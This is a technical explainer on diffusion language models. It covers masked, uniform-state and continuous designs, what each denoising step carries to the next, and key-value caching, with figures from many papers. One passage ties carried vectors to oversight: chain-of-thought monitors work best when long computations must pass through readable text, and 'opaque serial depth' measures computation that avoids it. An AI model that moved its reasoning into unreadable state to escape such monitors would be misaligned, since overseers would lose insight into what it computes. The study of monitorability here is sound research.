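# What masked and continuous diffusion language models carry from one denoising step to the next

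## How diffusion language models write text, and what one step can hand to the next

A diffusion language model writes a passage by starting from noise and refining the whole passage over many steps. It is the main alternative to the autoregressive model, the kind behind most chatbots, which writes one piece of text at a time from left to right. Diffusion first became common in image generation, and researchers began to adapt it to text in 2021. In *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) place the turning point in 2024, when small diffusion models began to match autoregressive ones in quality. Open diffusion language models now reach 100 billion parameters.

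The network runs many times over the same passage. In the most common design, each run passes only the unfinished text to the next. Other designs also pass along vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. Researchers don't yet fully know what these vectors can hold, or whether a model can use them to continue a computation that it never writes out as text.

### From tokens to probabilities

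Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Google's open model DiffusionGemma has about 262,000 entries, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026). The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector learned in training to represent that token. The embeddings then pass through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using information from other positions that it gathers through an operation called attention. The vector a layer computes at a position is called a hidden state.

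After the last layer, the network converts each hidden state into logits, one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of entry v is exp(ℓ_v) divided by the sum of exp(ℓ_u) over all entries u, where ℓ_v is the score of v. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities.

An autoregressive model predicts only the next token, appends the token it drew, and runs again, so a text of n tokens takes n runs. Each token depends only on the tokens before it, and the model never changes a token it has already written. A diffusion model instead works on a canvas, a fixed-length block of positions that it refines together. A denoising step is one run of the network over the whole canvas, followed by an update of the canvas. Attention works in both directions, so the end of a sentence can influence its beginning.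 The number of runs depends on the number of steps, not the number of tokens. DiffusionGemma, for example, fills a canvas of 256 tokens in about 12 steps on average. For longer texts, the model usually finishes one block, freezes it, and starts the next with the finished text as context.

Writing several tokens in one step is faster, but the model samples each position independently, so the tokens may not fit together. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", which the model can produce when "she sells" and "they sell" are both likely.

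### Adding noise and taking it away

Every diffusion model has two processes. The forward process gradually corrupts clean text until only noise is left. It involves no learning and is used to make training examples. In the reverse process, a trained network undoes the corruption, which lets it generate new text from fresh noise.

Masked diffusion adds noise to text by replacing tokens with a special mask symbol. At noise level t, between 0 and 1, the forward process masks each token independently with probability t. Training samples a random t, masks a text at that level, and scores the network on how much probability it gives to the original tokens at the masked positions, weighting the score by 1/t. The noisy text for any t can be made directly from the clean text, so training doesn't have to run denoising steps in sequence. Running them in sequence is harder to avoid when a step depends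 on vectors that only an earlier step could have produced.

To generate, the model starts at t = 1 with nothing but masks and moves to lower and lower noise levels. Jo, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion*, write out the rule for a step from level t to a lower level s. With the masking schedule above it reduces to something short:

- a position that already holds a token keeps it;
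- a masked position stays masked with probability s/t, and otherwise receives a token sampled from the network's prediction.

Practical samplers usually depart from this a little and fill in the positions where the prediction is most confident.

Continuous diffusion leaves out the mask symbol and adds noise to vectors that stand for the text, most simply the token embeddings. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, points out the attraction: embeddings accept Gaussian noise just as pixels do, so the methods of image generation carry over. In one common version the forward process mixes an embedding e with random noise ε into z_t = (1 − t)e + tε. In the reverse direction the network predicts the clean embedding, and the step from t to s is

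z_s = (s/t) z_t + (1 − s/t) ê,

where ê is the prediction. The fraction s/t from the masked rule turns up again. There it was the chance that a position stays blank, and here it is the share of the old noisy vector that survives.

In this example, a model writes the sentence "The cat drank milk", with one token per word, in three steps through the noise levels 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In the continuous version, each embedding has only two numbers, (1, 0) for "milk" and (0.8, 0.6) for "water". The numbers are invented. The last column shows only the vector at the fourth position; the other three vectors change in the same steps.

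| Noise level | Masked canvas (□ is the mask symbol) | Continuous canvas, fourth vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ | (−0.60, 0.90) |
| 2/3 | The □ □ □ | (−0.10, 0.70) |
| 1/3 | The cat □ milk | (0.425, 0.425) |
| 0 | The cat drank milk | (1.00, 0.00) |

In the masked model, each step writes one or two words and leaves the rest blank. In the continuous model, "milk" and "water" are equally likely at the first step. The prediction ê is the average of their embeddings weighted by probability, called a soft embedding. Here it is (0.9, 0.3), and the vector moves a third of the way towards it. At the second step, "milk" has a probability of 0.75, so ê is (0.95, 0.15), and the vector moves halfway towards it. At the last step, "milk" has nearly all the probability, and the vector moves all the way to ê. Rounding then turns the vector into a word by choosing the token that fits it best.

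The vector gives the third step a faint record of earlier predicted probabilities, which the masked canvas cannot store. If the forward process had mixed the same starting noise into "milk", the vector at level 1/3 would be about (0.47, 0.30). It is (0.425, 0.425) instead, and the whole difference comes from the probability that the first two steps gave to "water". In the masked run, the third position is still blank at that point, and the blank is the same whether "drank" had been nearly certain or one candidate among fifty.

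The forward process in uniform-state diffusion replaces tokens with random others from the vocabulary instead of using masks or vectors, so generation starts from random tokens. Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* that every token in plain masked diffusion changes state exactly once, so a wrong word stays wrong. A uniform-state model can instead overwrite any token at any step. The DiffusionGemma report illustrates this with a two-token canvas that goes from "blue moon" through "dark cloud" to "red sunset".

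### One form for every design

All these designs fit one description. Let x be the visible tokens on the canvas, mask symbols included, and c whatever vectors travel with them. A denoising step is then a function

(x, c) → (x′, c′),

and the pair on the right is the carried state, everything that the next step receives about the canvas. The prompt and the finished blocks stay fixed in the meantime, so the notation leaves them out.

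Standard masked diffusion has no c. In embedding diffusion, x stays empty until the final rounding, so c carries all the information from one step to the next. Most designs proposed since 2025 to repair masked diffusion keep x and add some form of c.

| What c holds | What that is | Are there tokens in x between steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy embeddings | One vector per position, part signal and part noise | No |
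| Last prediction | The previous step's estimate of the clean text, often as soft embeddings | In some designs |
| Vocabulary distribution | One probability per vocabulary entry at each position | In some designs |
| Hidden state | The last layer's vector at each position, before it becomes logits | Yes |
| Separate continuous variable | A second canvas of vectors with its own noise | Yes |
| Autoencoder latent | Vectors into which an encoder network has compressed a passage | Depends on the decoder |

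The rows differ in how much information they pass to the next step. A soft embedding is computed from the token probabilities, so it loses anything in the hidden state that does not affect them. Jo and colleagues pass the hidden state itself rather than the full distribution over the vocabulary, which in language modelling is usually a much longer vector. *Continuous Diffusion Model for Language Modeling*, by contrast, builds its noise process on the geometry of such distributions because, according to its abstract, signals get lost in jumps between discrete states.

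In *Continuously Augmented Discrete Diffusion model for Categorical Generative Modeling*, Zheng, Gong and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize masks as an information void, which they try to fill by running a continuous diffusion alongside the masked one. *CRoCoDiL* moves the diffusion into a continuous space that represents whole sentences, and a masked model turns the result back into words.

### Why the length of a computation matters

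Whether c affects what a model can compute depends on serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers always takes seven additions. If one person keeps a running total, each addition needs the result of the one before, so the serial depth is 7. Several people working together can add four pairs at once, then add the four sums in two pairs, then add the last two sums, which gives a serial depth of 3.

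A transformer's layers largely fix how many sequential operations it can do in one run. A longer canvas mostly adds parallel computation. More denoising steps allow a longer sequential computation, provided that intermediate results pass from one step to the next. Suppose a network has to add 64 numbers in pairs, which takes six rounds, but can only do three rounds in one run. The first step produces eight partial sums. The second step can finish the addition if it receives those sums, either in c or as tokens on the canvas. If c is empty and the sums aren't on the canvas, the second step has to start again from the 64 numbers.

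What one step hands to the next matters for oversight because developers check on models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that monitors do much better when they can read the chain of thought. Reading it helps most when long computations must pass through text. Researchers measure how much computation can avoid text as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable state.

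### The models of 2025 and 2026

Most open models use masked diffusion. LLaDA (2025), with 8 billion parameters, showed that a masked model trained from scratch could scale in much the way autoregressive models do, and it became the standard test bed for later research. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model from the same year, started from the weights of an autoregressive model. LLaDA2.0 scaled masked diffusion to 100 billion parameters in December 2025. The Chinese company Ant Group released the current generation, LLaDA2.2, on 27 July 2026, according to Yicai's *蚂蚁正式发布LLaDA2.2* (2026). It also has 100 billion parameters, and two control tokens let it delete text from the canvas and open slots for new text, according to its model card, inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash*. NVIDIA's Nemotron diffusion models, which have 3 to 35 billion parameters, also use masked diffusion.

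DiffusionGemma is the main uniform-state model. Google announced it on 10 June 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag 2026, *DiffusionGemma*). It has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them for each token. Alongside the tokens, it passes a soft embedding of its last prediction to the next step. The largest public model of this type before it was a 10-billion-parameter model that von Rütte and colleagues trained in 2025.

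Continuous diffusion nearly disappeared from language research after 2023. Dieleman suspects that one reason was an early measurement showing that a continuous model named Plaid was 64 times less compute-efficient to train than an autoregressive one. In 2026, *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively* rebuilt Plaid with a modern architecture and cut the factor to 20, close to the 16 that earlier work had estimated for masked diffusion. Sigma followed in October, with versions of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Mardani (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, calls it the first large-scale continuous model and reports results competitive with masked and autoregressive models on standard mathematics and coding tests. Sigma denoises embeddings block by block, and its training started from autoregressive weights.

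The company Inception released the newest commercial model, Mercury 3, on 19 October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury and generates 1,068 tokens per second, but doesn't state what type of noise it uses or what it carries between steps.

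## Masked diffusion: only tokens and masks are passed on

In standard masked diffusion, the carried state is the canvas and nothing else. LLaDA and Dream both work this way. One denoising step runs as follows:

1. The network looks up an embedding for every position. All blanks get the same embedding, so only their place on the canvas distinguishes them.
2. The transformer layers run over the prompt and the canvas, and their output gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary at every masked position.
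3. The sampler picks a token for each masked position, keeps a few of them, usually the most confident, and puts mask symbols back everywhere else.
4. The program deletes the hidden states, the probabilities and the rejected tokens. The next step starts from the new canvas.

*MetaState* (Xia, Li et al., 2026) traces a model as it writes "She bakes 4 eggs for her friends". In the first step, the network predicts a token for every position, but in the excerpt shown, the sampler keeps only "breakfast". By the third step, the network predicts "eggs" in the right place, but the sampler masks that position again, and it is still masked at the seventh step. The prediction for the last word changes from "her" to "every" to "friends" over three successive steps, and none of these predictions is recorded on the canvas.

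The first section gave the sampling rule for one particular schedule. For any schedule, let α_t be the probability that the forward process leaves a token visible at noise level t. In a step from t to a lower level s, a visible token stays as it is, and a masked position

- stays masked with probability (1 − α_s)/(1 − α_t);
- becomes token v with probability (α_s − α_t)/(1 − α_t) × p(v | x_t), where p(v | x_t) is the network's prediction for that position from the canvas x_t.

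This rule is the reverse posterior, with the network's prediction in place of the unknown clean token. If α_t = 1 − t, a masked token stays masked with probability s/t, as before.

Now number the canvases by the steps that remain, from x_T, which is all masks, to the finished text x_0. The probability of a whole run is

p(x_T) × p(x_{T−1} | x_T) × … × p(x_1 | x_2) × p(x_0 | x_1).

Each factor depends on only one earlier canvas, so the process is a Markov process, in which the past affects the future only through the present state.

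### Why the ideal prediction depends only on the canvas

Diffusion networks for images normally receive the noise level as an input. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* that an ideal masked model does not need this input.

Suppose a canvas such as "The cat □ milk" has L positions, n of them blank. A clean text that agrees with the visible tokens turns into this canvas with probability (1 − α_t)^n × α_t^(L−n), and any other text does so with probability zero. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate text is its ordinary frequency times this factor, divided by the sum of these products over all candidates. The factor is the same for every candidate that fits, so it cancels, and the result doesn't depend on t. The ideal prediction for the blank is how often each word appears there in texts that match the visible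 tokens.

Zheng and colleagues found that networks perform about equally well with and without the time input. The share of blanks on a long canvas indicates the noise level anyway. In uniform-state diffusion, however, the factor doesn't cancel, because a candidate text that disagrees with the canvas in many places is plausible only at a high noise level.

The result implies that in plain masked diffusion, an ideal network would gain nothing from receiving earlier predictions or hidden states. The current canvas contains all the tokens of the earlier ones. The earlier predictions and hidden states were computed from those tokens, so they add no evidence about the right word. If carrying them forward helps a real masked model, it helps because of practical limits, such as the network's finite number of layers or the sampler sometimes writing tokens that don't fit together.

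### What sampling throws away

Jo and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with a vocabulary of two tokens. In one case the network predicts the probabilities [0.49, 0.51], and in another [0.20, 0.80]. If the sampler draws the second token both times, the two cases look the same from then on, although the two tokens were almost equally likely in the first case.

The drawn token is still weak evidence of which prediction produced it, because the second token is drawn more often in the second case. An observer who thought both cases equally likely and then saw the second token should give [0.20, 0.80] a probability of 0.80/(0.80 + 0.51), or 61%. Positions that the sampler leaves masked don't provide even this weak evidence.

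Jo and colleagues call this problem the "sampling wall" because the probabilities aren't carried past sampling. Xia and colleagues call it the "Information Island" issue because continuous information stays within the step that produced it. *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models* (Rozonover, Minniti and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "hard reset" because the model processes the canvas as a new problem at every step. All three groups respond by passing vectors alongside the tokens.

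### How much the canvas could hold

The tokens and masks passed between steps hold far fewer bits than the model's hidden states take up. LLaDA has a vocabulary of about 126,000 tokens, and picking one takes log₂(126,000), or about 16.9 bits, so a canvas of 256 positions can hold at most about 4,340 bits. LLaDA's hidden states have 4,096 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, 256 of them take up 16.8 million bits, almost 3,900 times as much.

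Both figures are upper limits. Nearly all combinations of 256 tokens are gibberish, and a model that has to produce a good answer can't freely choose tokens to store information for later steps. Most of the canvas is also unchanged from the previous step. A step that fills four positions adds at most 68 bits through the choice of tokens and another 27 through the choice of positions.

The figure for the vectors is further from what they can usefully hold, because a network can use only what it has learned to write into a vector and read back out, and tiny differences between numbers may not affect it. The hidden states are also computed deterministically from the canvas. At the first step the canvas is all masks, so anyone with the prompt and the network can recompute all 16.8 million bits, which means they add no information in the information-theoretic sense.

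### Lost information and lost computation

Information is lost when it can't be worked out from what remains. If it can be worked out, but only by repeating earlier computation, then only that computation is lost.

When plain masked diffusion discards its hidden states after each step, it mostly loses computation rather than information. The hidden states are functions of the visible tokens, which never disappear, so a later step could recompute an earlier hidden state by masking the tokens written since then. A little information is lost because the canvas doesn't record which tokens those are.

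Recomputing limits how long a calculation can be, because a step has only so many layers. As in the earlier example of adding 64 numbers, a calculation that is too long for one step starts again from the beginning in the next if no intermediate result reaches the canvas, so even a hundred more steps would not help. Rozonover and colleagues also argue that each run of the network does a fixed amount of computation and that the reset keeps reasoning from building up over several runs.

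This also explains why there can be a serious bottleneck even when the visible tokens are passed on perfectly, because the second step receives all the information it needs but has too few layers to use it.

### What tokens and masks can still carry

A masked diffusion model can still carry out long computations when only tokens and masks are passed on, but it has to write the intermediate results onto the canvas. Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers*, proved this for Boolean circuits, which are layered networks of simple logic gates. They construct a masked model that computes one circuit layer per denoising step and writes the output of every gate as a token.

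The construction also uses the pattern of masks, since the model identifies the next circuit layer by checking which parts of the canvas are already filled. On a canvas of 256 positions, this pattern can hold up to 256 bits. If the sampler fills positions at random, the pattern shows only how far the run has progressed. If it fills the most confident positions first, the pattern also carries some information about the network's confidence.

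Without a way to erase tokens, however, this model needs one position for every gate, even though it uses most of the outputs only once. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, call the missing ability "failure to remask" and add it to the sampler. Their method, ReMDM, turns a visible token back into a mask with probability σ. To make up for this, it fills a blank with probability

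(α_s − (1 − σ)α_t)/(1 − α_t).

Suppose half the tokens are visible and 60% should be visible after the step. Ordinary sampling fills each blank with probability 0.2. If σ is 0.1, ReMDM erases a tenth of the visible tokens and fills each blank with probability 0.3, so the expected share is still 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Because the expected share still follows the schedule, the sampler works with networks trained without remasking. With enough steps, the quality of its text approaches that of an autoregressive model with the same architecture.

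One version of ReMDM stores the probability each token had when the sampler wrote it, and remasks tokens with lower probabilities more often. The sampler therefore carries one number per position from step to step, in addition to the tokens and masks. The network never receives these numbers, but they affect which tokens it receives.

Erasing turns the canvas into a reusable scratchpad. Jiang and colleagues proved that a circuit then needs space in proportion to its width, the largest number of gates in one layer. For a circuit with 1,000 layers of 100 gates each, their constructions need:

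| What the model can do | Positions on the canvas | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fill blanks only | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Fill blanks and remask tokens | 220 | 1,001 |
| Replace tokens directly | 110 | 1,001 |

These are existence proofs. They show that suitable networks exist, and leave open whether ordinary training would find them.

A second result from the same paper gives a small example of text that is used and then overwritten. The task is to produce a random string of zeros and ones with an even number of ones. A model that can replace tokens needs two steps. First it writes random digits followed by a 0, for example 1100. Then it keeps the first digit and replaces each later digit with a 1 if it differed from its left neighbour in the draft, and with a 0 otherwise, which gives 1010. The number of ones is always even because the draft ends in 0.

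If its network belongs to a standard class of constant-depth circuits, a model that can only fill blanks can't do this in any fixed number of steps on a canvas of the same length. Roughly, this is because the last digits would have to depend on a count over all the earlier ones, and such circuits can't count well enough.

The draft 1100 is readable, but it doesn't appear in the finished string, so anyone who wants to follow the calculation has to save the intermediate canvases. Erasing the draft also loses information, because it came from random draws and recomputation can't always recover it.

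Several newer models, including LLaDA2.2 and DiffusionGemma, can revise their text. A uniform-state canvas like DiffusionGemma's has no mask symbols, so it doesn't show which tokens are finished and which are noise. A model correcting a complete program faces the same difficulty. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the model must choose the positions to edit in a single run, with no blanks to guide it.

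*Stop the Flip-Flop* (Xiang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined Saber and WINO, two methods that let Dream and LLaDA erase tokens they have already filled in. Both methods use erasure as a check on finished tokens more than as memory, and the check is mostly redundant. About 99% of Saber's erasures and close to 90% of WINO's ended with the same token back in the same place. That is what one would expect if the network simply recomputes its prediction from a canvas that has barely changed. While a token is erased, the other positions are predicted without it, which lowers their confidence and slows down the run.

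### Steps that change nothing

Jo and colleagues suggest that the sampling wall may cause two known problems of masked models. One is the idle step, which leaves the canvas unchanged. In *Beyond Masked and Unmasked*, Chao, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated the standard sampler and found that 37% of 1,024 steps were idle.

The number follows from the schedule alone. With T equal steps and α_t = 1 − t, any given token appears in a particular step with probability 1/T. The chance that none of L tokens appears is (1 − 1/T)^L, so the expected number of idle steps is

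T(1 − 1/T)^L ≈ T e^(−L/T).

For T = L = 1,024, this comes to about 376 idle steps. With 256 steps on the same canvas, fewer than 2% would be idle, and a sampler that fills a fixed number of positions in each step has no idle steps. The 37% figure therefore doesn't measure how well a network reasons.

After an idle step, a network without a time input receives the same canvas and computes the same probabilities, because no other state is carried over. The sampler can therefore reuse the old probabilities. Zheng and colleagues also skip the idle steps by calculating when the next token will appear and jumping to that moment. Their method produces text with the same probabilities as the original procedure, up to 20 times faster.

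Chao and colleagues' method, MDM-Prime, instead splits each token into several sub-tokens and masks these separately. Their example has a vocabulary of four tokens, "bird", "cat", "dog" and "frog", coded as 00, 01, 10 and 11. A step can reveal only that the second digit is 1, which leaves the choice between "cat" and "frog" to a later step. With two sub-tokens per token, the formula gives about 14% idle steps instead of 37%.

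On a standard collection of web text, MDM-Prime reached a perplexity of 15.36, compared with 21.52 for earlier masked models and 17.54 for an autoregressive one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Measuring it doesn't involve generating text, so the gain can't come from avoiding idle steps. This suggests that partly revealed tokens are useful in themselves. MDM-Prime adds them without passing on any dense vectors.

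### Answers that appear and then vanish

The other problem is temporal oscillation. *Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct on four sets of mathematics problems. After every step, it graded the answer in the network's complete prediction, including the tokens that the sampler was about to discard. In one problem, the prediction contained the correct answer, 25, at step 55, but the answer had changed to 2 by the last step, step 64.

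The table gives the percentage of problems with a correct final answer, and the percentage with a correct answer at any step.

| Problem set | Final, 128 tokens | Any step, 128 tokens | Final, 512 tokens | Any step, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 68.5 | 80.5 | 78.2 | 80.3 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 27.4 | 40.2 | 35.8 | 47.2 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 84.0 | 91.3 | 84.7 | 86.7 |
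| Countdown (reach a target number) | 20.3 | 28.1 | 16.4 | 21.1 |

A plain masked model can't change a token once it is on the canvas, so the correct answers that later disappeared were predicted while at least some of their positions were still masked. The "any step" columns count a question as correct if any one of many attempts is right. Some of those attempts will be right by luck, so not all of the gap is knowledge that the model had and then lost. Picking the step with the right answer also requires already knowing that answer.

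A fairer test is how much a method can recover without that knowledge. Wang and colleagues took a vote over the answers from all steps, giving later steps more weight. On GSM8K with 128 tokens, this raised accuracy from 68.5% to 70.1%, closing a small part of the 12-point gap. When all steps had equal weight, accuracy fell slightly.

They also trained the model with a reward for keeping its answer stable from step to step, whether or not the answer was right. Accuracy rose by an average of 24.7 percentage points on Countdown and by at most 2 points on GSM8K. The trained model still passed on only tokens and masks, so the bottleneck alone can't explain the poor results on Countdown. It also can't explain why the gap on GSM8K shrinks to 2 points with 512 tokens, since the model still carries the same kind of state.

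*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* reports that a different team, which developed a method called Prophet, found that the correct answer is often identifiable halfway through a run. When that happens, the later steps mostly recompute a result that an earlier step already reached. Prophet measures the difference in confidence between the two leading candidates. Once the difference is large enough, it fills in all remaining tokens in one step, which cuts the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4 on LLaDA and Dream.

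Xia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the role of the bottleneck. They gave LLaDA a small memory that carries over from step to step. On a subset of GSM8K, the original model had the correct answer at some step in 79% of problems but at the end in only 63%. With the memory, the model still had the correct answer at some step in 79% of problems, and had it at the end in 66%. This narrowed the 16-point gap by 3 points, though some of the gain may be due to extra training that the original model did not receive.

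## Caches as memory between steps

A plain masked model needs only the canvas for its next step, but programs that run such models often keep some of the intermediate vectors because reusing them saves time. The idea comes from left-to-right models, where a key-value cache is standard.

### The exact cache of a left-to-right model

In each attention layer, the network turns the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. Position i compares its query with the keys of all the positions it can see, and takes a weighted average of their values:

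output at i = Σ_j w_ij v_j, with weights w_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d),

where d is the length of a key. In a left-to-right model, a position sees only itself and the positions before it. Nothing at position 5 depends on token 6, so the keys and values at position 5 stay the same in every layer, however the text continues. The program stores them once. To write the next token, it runs the network on the newest position alone and reads everything else from the cache.

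This cache saves computation without changing the result. Anyone with the text and the network can recompute every number in it, so it holds no information that the text lacks.

### Why attention in both directions makes a cache stale

Suppose a masked canvas changes from "The □ □ □" to "The cat □ □". In the first layer, the key and value at "The" come from the embedding of "The" alone, so they don't change. But the first layer's output at "The" is an average over all four positions, one of which now holds "cat" instead of a blank. The second layer computes its keys and values from that output, so they change. One new token therefore makes the cached keys and values out of date at every position in every layer after the first.

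*dKV-Cache* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second obstacle to caching. In left-to-right generation, the next position is fixed in advance, so the program computes only that one. A masked model can fill any blank, and the choice is made only after the network has run.

Without a cache, the model has to process the whole text at every step. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *dLLM-Cache* that writing N tokens in N steps takes on the order of N³ computation, compared with N² for a left-to-right model with a cache.

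### Block diffusion

Block diffusion makes the cache exact again by restricting attention. Each position attends to its whole block and all earlier blocks, but not to later ones. Once a block is finished, later tokens can't affect its keys and values, so the program can store them permanently. The last denoising step still had masked positions in its input, so the network has to process the finished block once more to compute the keys and values to store. The current block has no exact cache, so the network recomputes every position in it at every step.

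The model must be trained for this pattern of attention, which doubles the forward computation in training, according to Ma and colleagues. LLaDA can generate text block by block without this training, but its attention still crosses block boundaries in both directions, so later tokens keep changing the vectors of finished blocks.

Like the cache of a left-to-right model, an exact block cache adds nothing to the text it was computed from.

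### Approximate caches for existing models

Models such as LLaDA and Dream were not trained with block-restricted attention. In 2025, several groups found that most of the keys and values in these models barely change between neighbouring steps, so a program can reuse old ones with a small error. Researchers usually compare old and new vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

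*Fast-dLLM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fills the canvas in blocks, usually of 32 tokens. At the start of each block, it stores the keys and values of the prompt and the earlier blocks. It reuses them for every step within the block and refreshes them all at the end. In LLaDA, the similarity of keys and values between steps in the same block was close to 1, but clearly lower between steps far apart. Larger blocks save more time, but accuracy falls as the stored vectors become outdated. A second version, DualCache, also stores the keys and values of the blanks after the current block.

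Fast-dLLM's often-quoted 27.6-fold speed-up comes from problems with long prompts and answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Writing several tokens per step accounts for a factor of 13.3, and DualCache for the remaining factor of about 2.1. Accuracy fell from 77.3% to 76.0%.

Ma and colleagues store keys and values only for positions that are already filled. They found that these vectors keep fluctuating while a position is blank, change most when the model writes a token there, and then settle. Their program therefore waits one extra step before storing them. In the step that writes "cat", the network's input at that position is still a blank, so the vectors from that step describe a blank. If the program stored them at once, all later steps would use the blank's vectors instead of the new word's until the next refresh. Without the delay, accuracy fell to nearly zero when the program reused cached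 vectors for most positions.

Besides keys and values, Liu and colleagues' dLLM-Cache stores the outputs of each layer's attention and of its feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. It refreshes the prompt's entries at long intervals and the response's at shorter ones. Between refreshes, it computes a new value vector for every response position, compares it with the stored one, and fully recomputes the quarter of positions that changed most. This works because a change in a position's value vector strongly predicts a change in its attention and feed-forward outputs.

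The table gives results for LLaDA-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, with only the cache added.

| Method | What it stores | Full refresh | Speed-up | Accuracy without and with cache (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-dLLM | Keys and values of the prompt and earlier blocks | After each block of 32 tokens | 3.2× | 79.3 → 79.5 |
| dKV-Cache-Decode | Keys and values of the prompt and written tokens | Every 8 steps | 1.9× | 77.6 → 78.9 |
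| dLLM-Cache | Keys, values, attention and feed-forward outputs everywhere | Prompt every 50 steps, response more often | 4.3× | 77.5 → 78.5 |

The speed-ups aren't directly comparable, because the groups used different prompts and hardware, and a cache saves more work when the prompt is long. The accuracy differences are too small to mean much, but scores did drop on some other tests. Dream's score on the programming test MBPP fell from 56.6% to 53.2% with Wu and colleagues' cache, and LLaDA's score on the science test GPQA fell from 30.8% to 28.1% with Ma and colleagues' cache.

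Using fewer steps instead of the cache gives much lower accuracy. LLaDA's base model scored 69% on GSM8K with 256 steps, and 71% when Liu and colleagues added the cache. When they cut the steps to 32 instead, it scored 22%.

The evidence that stale vectors can help is mixed. Ma and colleagues' cache raised LLaDA's score on the programming test HumanEval from 39.6% to 46.3%, a gain of only 11 problems out of 164. They take the gain as a sign that the model normally makes poor use of its context. But when Liu and colleagues tested the same method on HumanEval, the score fell from 38.7% to 37.2%.

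### Deciding when and where to refresh

Newer methods replace the fixed schedule with a measurement. *Attention Is All You Need for KV Cache in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) found that keys and values drift more in deeper layers, so its method keeps the shallow layers' cache and recomputes only from a chosen layer upwards. It decides when to recompute by tracking the token that receives the most attention. This token drifts least, so if its vectors have changed, the others have probably changed more. The method reached a 6.8-times speed-up on GSM8K. On two models, *d²Cache* (2025) ran 3.4 and 3.3 times as fast as the models without a cache, compared with 2.8 and 2.5 times for Fast-dLLM, and its average scores were one to two points higher.

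*EntropyCache* (2026) found that LLaDA's value vectors drift more when the model has just written a token it was unsure about. In *Polestar* (2026), writing the word "May" caused more drift at related words such as "April". Tokens with high drift near the current block also caused a disproportionate share of the total cache error, and *Polestar* updates mainly these tokens.

A sampler that can erase tokens, such as Saber, makes caching harder, because the program may have stored vectors that depend on a word no longer on the canvas. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Archer*, store only the prompt's keys and values and recompute the whole response at every step. They refresh the prompt once K positions in the response differ from the canvas that produced the cache. Under smoothness assumptions, they proved that the error in any logit is at most

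Γ √D,

where D is the number of differing positions and Γ depends on the network. Four times as many changes thus double the bound, however many steps have passed.

The speed-up from caching depends on the lengths of the prompt and the response. With a prompt of 768 tokens and a response of 256, a cached step processes a quarter of the positions and takes about a quarter of the computation. If one step in ten is a full refresh, the speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 3.1. On three programming benchmarks, Archer was on average 2.57 times as fast as standard LLaDA and scored 33.6%, against 32.3% for standard LLaDA and 32.9% for Saber without a cache.

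He and colleagues suggest that old prompt vectors can prevent mistakes. In a model without a cache, a wrong tentative token changes the prompt's vectors, which can then make the same wrong token more likely in the next step. A stale cache interrupts this loop until the next refresh. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell as K increased. This fits the explanation, but a gain of about one point is weak evidence.

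### What a stale cache remembers

A stale cache retains information about earlier canvases. In plain masked diffusion, where tokens stay once written, the old vectors can at most show which tokens the model has written since the last refresh.

If the sampler can erase words, the cache can hold traces of words that are no longer on the canvas. Suppose the program refreshes the prompt's cached vectors when the canvas reads "The dog □ □", and the sampler then erases "dog" and writes "cat". Until the next refresh, the network reads prompt vectors that it computed when "dog" was on the canvas. The next prediction therefore depends on the cache as well as the current canvas, so the process is Markov only if the carried state includes the cache.

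The cache still adds no information to a complete record of the canvases, because someone with that record, the prompt, the network and the refresh times could recompute every stored vector.

### Whether stale caches change the answer

The caching studies include examples where caching changed the wording of the output. With Wu and colleagues' DualCache, one solution ended with "The final result is 3" instead of the original model's "So, the value is 3". Benchmarks that grade only the final answer don't detect such changes.

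Dou and Shu (2026), in *Faster but Different*, had LLaDA-V, a version of LLaDA that also takes images, describe 300 pictures with and without Fast-dLLM. The model didn't sample at random, so any difference between the descriptions came from the settings. With the cache refreshed every 32 steps, the model processed the picture afresh in only 4 of the 128 steps.

The descriptions had much less in common than one would expect from the benchmark scores. The number of words that appeared in both versions, divided by the number that appeared in either, averaged 0.41 to 0.42. The description of one painting changed from a street scene with a man on a horse to an ancient Roman courtyard with ruins. Changing the threshold for writing several tokens at once did not affect the overlap, at least over the narrow range of speeds it produced, but refreshing the cache more often increased it. At the most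 frequent setting, the descriptions were nearly identical, but the speed-up fell from more than 10 times to 1.3 times.

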